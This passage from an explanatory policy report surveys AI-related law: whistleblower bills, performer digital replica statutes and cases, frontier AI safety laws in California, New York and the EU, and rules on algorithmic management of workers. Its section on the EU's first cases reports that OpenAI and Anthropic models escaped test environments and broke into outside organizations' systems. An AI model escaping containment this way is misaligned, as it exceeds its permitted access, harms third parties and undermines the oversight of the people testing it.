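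S. 1792 would also cover the contractor if the report went to a recipient on the bill's list. An attack on a power grid is surely a substantial and specific danger. But the developer could argue that adding a filter was an appropriate response, and the contractor would have to show that the filter was inadequate. If a court treated the unpaid $40,000 of the fee as lost pay, double back pay would be $80,000 plus interest, and the contractor could claim further compensation.

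Gitau and colleagues read S. 1792 as excluding a tester who works for an independent evaluation organization under an unpaid partnership with the developer, because the tester is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. The EU rules expressly cover people who work for a developer's contractors and suppliers, but it is less clear whether they cover people working under an unpaid partnership.

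### Remaining gaps in the bill

Gitau and colleagues support S. 1792 and want Congress to strengthen it. Their July 2026 analysis recommends changes in several areas besides outside testers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps staff at AI companies raise concerns, published the analysis. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the analysis, a commentary on SB 53, and the article with Sayidali and Ganz, so much of the published criticism of these laws comes from one small group of advocates.

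The analysis recommends dropping the "appropriate response" test, since no other federal whistleblower law has one and courts could take years to settle what it means. The objection is convincing because the whistleblower would have to prove that the company's response was inadequate, while the company holds most of the evidence.

The bill protects reports of violations of federal law, but Congress has passed few rules on frontier AI. An employee who reported a violation of California's SB 53 would have to rely on the state's protections, unless the violation also created a danger that met the federal test.

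**Agreements that deter reporting.** S. 1792 would make an agreement unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report. It would not punish a company for writing the agreement, so it would do little for an employee who is still deciding whether to speak and does not know the agreement would be unenforceable. The analysis recommends a ban on such agreements, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

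The bill provides double back pay but doesn't specify whether that includes unvested shares, and a court has held that stock options are not wages. It also has no provision for employees on work visas, who could lose the right to live in the United States if they lose their job.

**Penalties.** The analysis proposes fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and prison for managers who knowingly retaliate. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $50 million, 5,000 times California's maximum. These may be the hardest changes to pass, because the bill has attracted support from both parties partly by requiring so little of companies.

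Retaliation can be hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The analysis proposes that the law presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proves otherwise. California already has such a presumption, but it helps only if the law protects the report, and concerns about a legal product might not qualify.

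Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, but neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 would protect such a warning. The analysis would protect one if official channels had failed, if using them would be futile, or if the danger were imminent, which is close to the EU rule. Its proposed protection would exclude classified information, so it would not help Google's staff expose misuse of Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks.

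### What a report can set in motion

A protected report does not oblige the company to change anything. The whistleblower keeps their job or wins compensation, but the model stays on sale unless someone else is able and willing to act.

LawAI finds a serious weakness in California's whistleblower protection. Employees' reports of catastrophic risk go to the attorney general, who has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, has no clear power to make them change course. No federal agency has established authority over such risks. The EU is better placed because the AI Office can investigate a breach, demand information and seek fines.

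Whistleblowing in finance has been productive largely because the SEC can punish the companies that people report. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers whistleblowers a reward.

When no regulator can intervene, a disclosure works only if it persuades customers, staff or the company itself to act. Microsoft acted against an Israeli military unit in 2025 partly because of leaked documents, but a leak about Project Nimbus that October had no such effect. According to Breese, the Nimbus leak showed that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to warn Israel if any court or police force ordered them to hand over Israel's data. Google still had the contract when Liguori resigned a year later.

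The best-known disclosures by AI staff, including Kokotajlo's and Liguori's, did not rely on any of the new rules. SB 53 and the EU protections are so recent that a retaliation case under either would hardly have had time to reach a judgment by early December 2026. The public may not learn of reports to California's attorney general, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027, however, the attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of these reports.

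## Statutes and regulators

A whistleblower's report leads to action only if a law gives somebody the power to act. Legislatures can create that power, and they can also bind companies that have no union and protect people who never signed a contract with those companies. California, New York and the European Union have legislated on three things that unions and employees have also tried to limit: copying performers, releasing dangerous AI models, and managing workers with software.

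### Digital replica laws

California's two main laws on digital replicas grew out of the 2023 actors' strike. SAG-AFTRA sponsored both, and Governor Newsom signed them on September 17, 2024.

AB 2602 deals with contracts for personal or professional services. Under the text, which Public.law's *Labor Code section 927* reproduces, a clause is unenforceable if it meets all of these conditions:

- It lets the other party use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
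- It has no "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights in clear, signed terms nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

Under AB 2602, if a nonunion actor with no lawyer signs away the right to use their likeness "in any media, forever", the producer cannot rely on that clause to generate new scenes. The law would not invalidate the same vague clause if a lawyer had negotiated it and the actor had signed clear commercial terms. Nor would it invalidate a specific clause that the actor signed without any advice. The bill's author told the state Senate that it would require "informed consent and proper representation", but a producer needs only a specific description or a represented actor.

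The phrase "reasonably specific description" also appears in the actors' 2023 contract, and California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) describes the bill as building on the settlement of the strikes. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, at first opposed the bill unless it was amended. California Assembly's *AB 2602* shows that a committee made many of the changes the association wanted, and by the Senate hearing in July 2024 the bill had no recorded opponents. The studios had already accepted similar terms from the union, so the law changed little for them.

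Because of its exception for union contracts, AB 2602 does almost nothing for an actor working under SAG-AFTRA's film agreement. It mostly helps people outside the union, such as nonunion actors, audiobook narrators and presenters of training videos. The union still gains, because a producer can no longer save money by getting unlimited replica rights from someone with no adviser.

AB 2602 sets no fine and names no regulator. It only removes the producer's permission to use a replica, so an actor who wants to sue must do so under another law. California's older likeness law covers advertising and merchandise, but a living actor whose replica appears in a film has a less certain claim.

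Under California's *AB 1836* (2024), anyone who puts a replica of a deceased person in a film, program or sound recording without the heirs' consent owes them $10,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater. The right lasts for 70 years after death. The law exempts news, satire, parody and most biographical portrayals, and it applies only to acts in California. Heirs cannot recover damages for uses that occurred before they registered their claim with the state. A studio might consider $10,000 a low price for using a dead star's likeness, so the law's effect depends on whether heirs can prove that a license would have cost more. The Motion Picture Association and the Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836*.

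New York has a contract rule much like AB 2602, which took effect in January 2025, but a difference in wording could weaken New York's version. Read literally, New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) may leave a vague clause enforceable if the licensing terms are clear and signed, even when no lawyer negotiated them. A court might treat that as a drafting error.

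In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul went to SAG-AFTRA's New York office to sign two more bills the union had championed, according to *These Protections Confront The Very Real And Immediate Risks* (2025). One requires consent for replicas of dead performers in films and similar works. According to National Law Review, it covers people who lived in New York when they died, and their heirs can claim the greater of $2,000 or the profits from the use, and possibly punitive damages.

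The other law, which took effect on June 9, 2026, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. The penalty is $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law firm Croke Fairchild points out in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* that the law does not specify who enforces it, gives nobody an express right to sue, and does not settle whether a violation means one advertisement, one placement or one day. The firm expects the state attorney general to enforce it under general powers.

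California followed in September 2026 with SB 1050, which also requires disclosure of AI-generated performers in advertisements (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026)). Advertisers had argued that it places "severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). The burden looks modest next to the union's commercials contract, under which a producer pays 1.5 session fees for a synthetic performer. But the disclosure laws also bind producers that haven't signed the contract.

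SAG-AFTRA's film and commercials contracts were not written for fashion models, but a New York law covers them. The Fashion Workers Act restricts replicating models without their express consent, and SAG-AFTRA supported it, according to 4As' *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*.

In November 2026 the British actors' union Equity organized a letter calling on the government to create "personality rights" for everyone, including politicians and the general public. Equity said more than 5,000 members had signed (Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026)).

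### Replica cases in court

The new laws have produced hardly any cases. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 1836* listed no major litigation under that law as of May 2026. A law like AB 2602 may work without lawsuits if lawyers stop writing vague clauses, but nobody seems to have measured whether they have.

Performers and their heirs have relied on older laws instead. In 2024 the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued a media company that had used AI to imitate his voice in an hour-long special. The parties settled within months and agreed to a permanent injunction against further use of the video, according to the law firm Benesch.

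In a harder case that began that May, two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software. They alleged that Lovo had misled them about what it would do with their recordings and then sold clones of their voices. Judge Oetken (2025) wrote in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* that the case raised difficult questions, some of which no court had faced before. In July 2025 the judge allowed the actors to pursue their contract claims, claims under New York's privacy and consumer protection laws, and one copyright claim, according to *Lovo To Face New York Civil Rights Law Claims* (2025) by Pollock Cohen, the actors' lawyers. The judge rejected the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025).

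New York's surviving privacy law dates from 1903, and the legislature extended it to voices in 1995. It requires written consent before anyone uses a person's likeness or voice for advertising or trade, and lets that person seek an injunction and damages (Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*).

In May 2026, two years into the case, Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which normally means liquidation (Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*). If the actors win, they will have to share whatever is left with Lovo's other creditors.

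### One replica under a contract and a statute

Suppose a union actor films a commercial in New York for a producer that has signed SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract. The producer then makes a second commercial with a digital replica of the actor, without asking. For performing in person, the actor would have earned a $1,000 session fee and $9,000 in use and holding fees, and the producer would have paid another $2,000 into the union's benefit plans. (These are invented figures, not the contract's rates.)

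| | Union contract | New York privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case? | The union | The actor |
| Who decides? | An arbitrator | A state or federal court |
| How long might it take? | About a year to 15 months, judging by the newsroom cases | In *Lovo*, 420 days to a ruling that the case could go ahead, and no trial after two years |
| What does it cost the actor? | Nothing beyond union dues | A lawyer's fee, often a third of the winnings |
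| What is it likely to bring? | About $10,000, plus $2,000 for the benefit plans | Damages that may start from the same $10,000, plus punitive damages if the producer knew it had no consent |
| Can it take the commercial off the air? | Less certain, since arbitrators in such cases mainly award money | Yes, by injunction |
| Whom can it reach? | Producers that signed the contract | Anyone who used the replica |

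If the court awarded $10,000 and the lawyer took a third, the actor would keep about $6,700, which is less than they would get under the contract, and they would probably get it later. Few lawyers would take such a small case unless they expected punitive damages or could sue for many people at once, as Lehrman and Sage's lawyers are trying to do. So the contract is the better option for most working actors.

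A star might prefer to go to court, because a famous face can be worth far more than union minimums and the star may care more about stopping the commercial than about the fee. The statute is also the only route for a nonunion actor, or against a scammer who has no contract with the union. A union member can probably use both routes, because arbitration over the contract does not usually decide a person's separate legal rights.

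The contract would matter more if the second production were a film. New York's privacy law covers advertising and trade, and courts have generally given films and other expressive works much more freedom, but the film contract's consent rule would still apply.

Federal copyright law could also defeat a state claim. David Greene, a former radio host, sued Google over an AI voice that he says imitates his own. According to Vondran Legal, Google moved the case to federal court in March 2026 and argued that the Copyright Act completely overrides his state-law claims. If courts widely accepted that argument, many state replica claims would fail, and union contracts would again be the main protection for performers covered by them.

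### What the frontier AI laws require

Contracts and petitions have barely addressed the risk that a powerful model causes a disaster. Employees cannot insist on bargaining over that risk, and most of the people exposed to it do not work for the companies developing these models. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that apply to the developers directly.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
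|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to start in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Which models? | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same threshold, after amendments | All general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Which companies have the heaviest duties? | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models above the higher threshold, whatever their revenue |
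| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, keep models secure, report serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
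| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |

For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.02 percent of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum is $150 million, or 3 percent. The developer could easily afford the Californian fine, but it would probably want to avoid the publicity and the court case.

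SB 53 requires a developer to write its own safety framework and follow it, which makes a published principle closer to a contract with the state. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Google had no such obligation when it deleted its weapons pledge in 2025, and SB 53 would not have created one, because the framework covers only catastrophic risks. The law's definition of those risks also excludes lawful federal government activity, and the EU's AI Act excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes. These laws therefore offer little to the Google employees who objected to the Pentagon agreement.

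The only public dispute over compliance with SB 53 to draw much attention began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. Companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can include ambiguous wording that later excuses them. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the Midas Project could not sue, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed by early December.

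Both state laws are weaker than their first versions. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. SB 53 replaced it a year later. New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that cut the penalties and dropped the ban.

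### The EU's first cases

The AI Office faced its first test within weeks of receiving its enforcement powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organizations.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

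In December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious argument that the AI Act does not cover either incident, because both happened during tests and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers raised this doubt in October. The Commission can answer that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. Both provisions mention development, so a court may have to decide which prevails. A likely compromise is that a company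 must manage the risks of developing a model it sells, but not of a research model it never releases. That would leave a large gap, because the strongest models spend months inside the labs before release, and some never leave.

Even if the cases fail, the AI Office has required two frontier labs to explain how they contain their models, which no union or group of employees has done. The McClatchy journalists' contracts gave them no such power over Anthropic, although the tool they objected to ran on its model.

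### Proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal law on the safety of frontier AI. The three main proposals from members of Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of powerful models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised this bill since August, when it would have had the new regulator set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.
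- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

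The FRONTIER Act changed a lot during 2026. In August, when Trahan's co-sponsor was the Republican Jay Obernolte, it would also have required the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then have restricted the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for another 90 days on a final one. The bill allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million a day in the most serious cases. In exchange, it would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency (Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026)). By December, none of the three proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

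A smaller bill addresses the antitrust risk that rival labs face if they agree to hold back, as some of their employees asked them to do over the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. The bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if their only purpose is to reduce a security risk and they give written notice first. It probably would not protect labs that agreed to refuse a customer.

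These bills will die if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### AI in the management of workers

A union contract can bar managers from disciplining workers based on an algorithm's output, but about 93 percent of private-sector workers in the United States have no union. Unions have therefore asked legislatures for rules that cover all workers.

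California's legislature passed the best-known attempt in 2025. SB 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have required employers to give workers written notice at least 30 days before using an automated system for decisions such as pay, hiring and discipline. It would also have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or fire anyone. Governor Newsom vetoed it on October 13. He objected that it would require notices from any business using even harmless tools, and he wanted to see first how new state privacy regulations worked.

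The unions returned with narrower bills, and on September 30, 2026 Newsom signed four that the California Federation of Labor Unions had backed. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the new laws bar employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire a worker, require them to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff or relocation, and prohibit them from using surveillance tools in bathrooms. The governor's summary does not mention a general duty to give notice of AI tools, the part of SB 7 he had criticized most.

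The word "solely" could let employers evade the rule. If Larkfield, the invented insurer, had software pick adjusters to fire and a manager approved each name in four seconds, the company could say that a human had decided. Senator Edward Markey's No Robot Bosses Act, a federal bill that has not advanced, would bar employers from relying "predominantly" on automated systems, a standard that would be harder to evade but also harder to apply. The layoff disclosure has a similar weakness, because the employer knows best whether AI caused a layoff and has a reason to name another cause. McClatchy's unions also have difficulty proving that AI replaced their members, but their contract lets them take the company to arbitration.

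The same package protects the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgment when AI tools produce recommendations about a patient's care. Kaiser Permanente's unions had won a promise of human evaluation only "as appropriate". The statute covers providers across the state, whether or not they have a union.

Federal labor law leaves states little room to regulate private-sector bargaining, so California's legislature can forbid firing by algorithm but cannot order a private employer to bargain with a union over AI.

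The EU's main rules for AI at work are in the AI Act. Systems that companies use to hire, promote, monitor or dismiss people, or to allocate their tasks, count as high-risk. Developers must test and document these systems, and employers must have people oversee them and tell workers about them. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect a week earlier and postponed them to December 2, 2027. Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery, will start on August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

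The Commission had a practical reason for the 16-month delay, since the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. But German and French workers will wait until the end of 2027 for the Act's main duties on workplace systems, while the four McClatchy newspapers in Washington State had a contract in force by summer 2026 that bars the company from replacing staff with AI. Since February 2025, the Act has banned workplace systems that infer employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

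### Repeal, federal override and missing regulators

A governor can veto a bill before it becomes law, and the EU's postponement shows that legislators can remove most of a law's force for a time. Governments can weaken a law in other ways after it has passed.

A statute is harder to undo than an order from a president or governor, because repealing it takes a new vote of the legislature. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it without a vote of Congress on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

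Congress can also override state laws, since federal law prevails where the two conflict. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but it leaves companies unsure whether the law will last. Hilfer (2026) warned advertisers of this uncertainty in *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images*, just after New York passed its disclosure law.

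Federal bills that override state laws sometimes include a benefit that unions want. SAG-AFTRA has campaigned for the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone in the US a right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would require online platforms to remove unauthorized replicas when notified. A letter supporting it drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). But the bill would override state replica laws, except for claims that already existed on January 2, 2025. California's AB 1836 would apparently meet that cutoff by one day. The bill would override New York's December 2025 law on replicas of dead performers, although the union had celebrated its signing six months before the letter. Supporting the bill is probably still a good trade for the union, since most states have no comparable law.

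A union contract clause applies whether federal or state law prevails. If Congress overrode every state digital replica law, the studios would still have to get actors' consent and pay them as agreed in 2026, until the contract expires in 2030.

Finally, a legislature can leave a law in place without giving anyone the means to enforce it. The NLRB's 345 days without a quorum had much the same effect on the National Labor Relations Act. New York's advertising law names no enforcer. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers outside the big labs some of the computing power needed to study advanced AI, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The three proposals in Congress would all depend on a new Commerce Department office whose staff Congress would have to fund every year.
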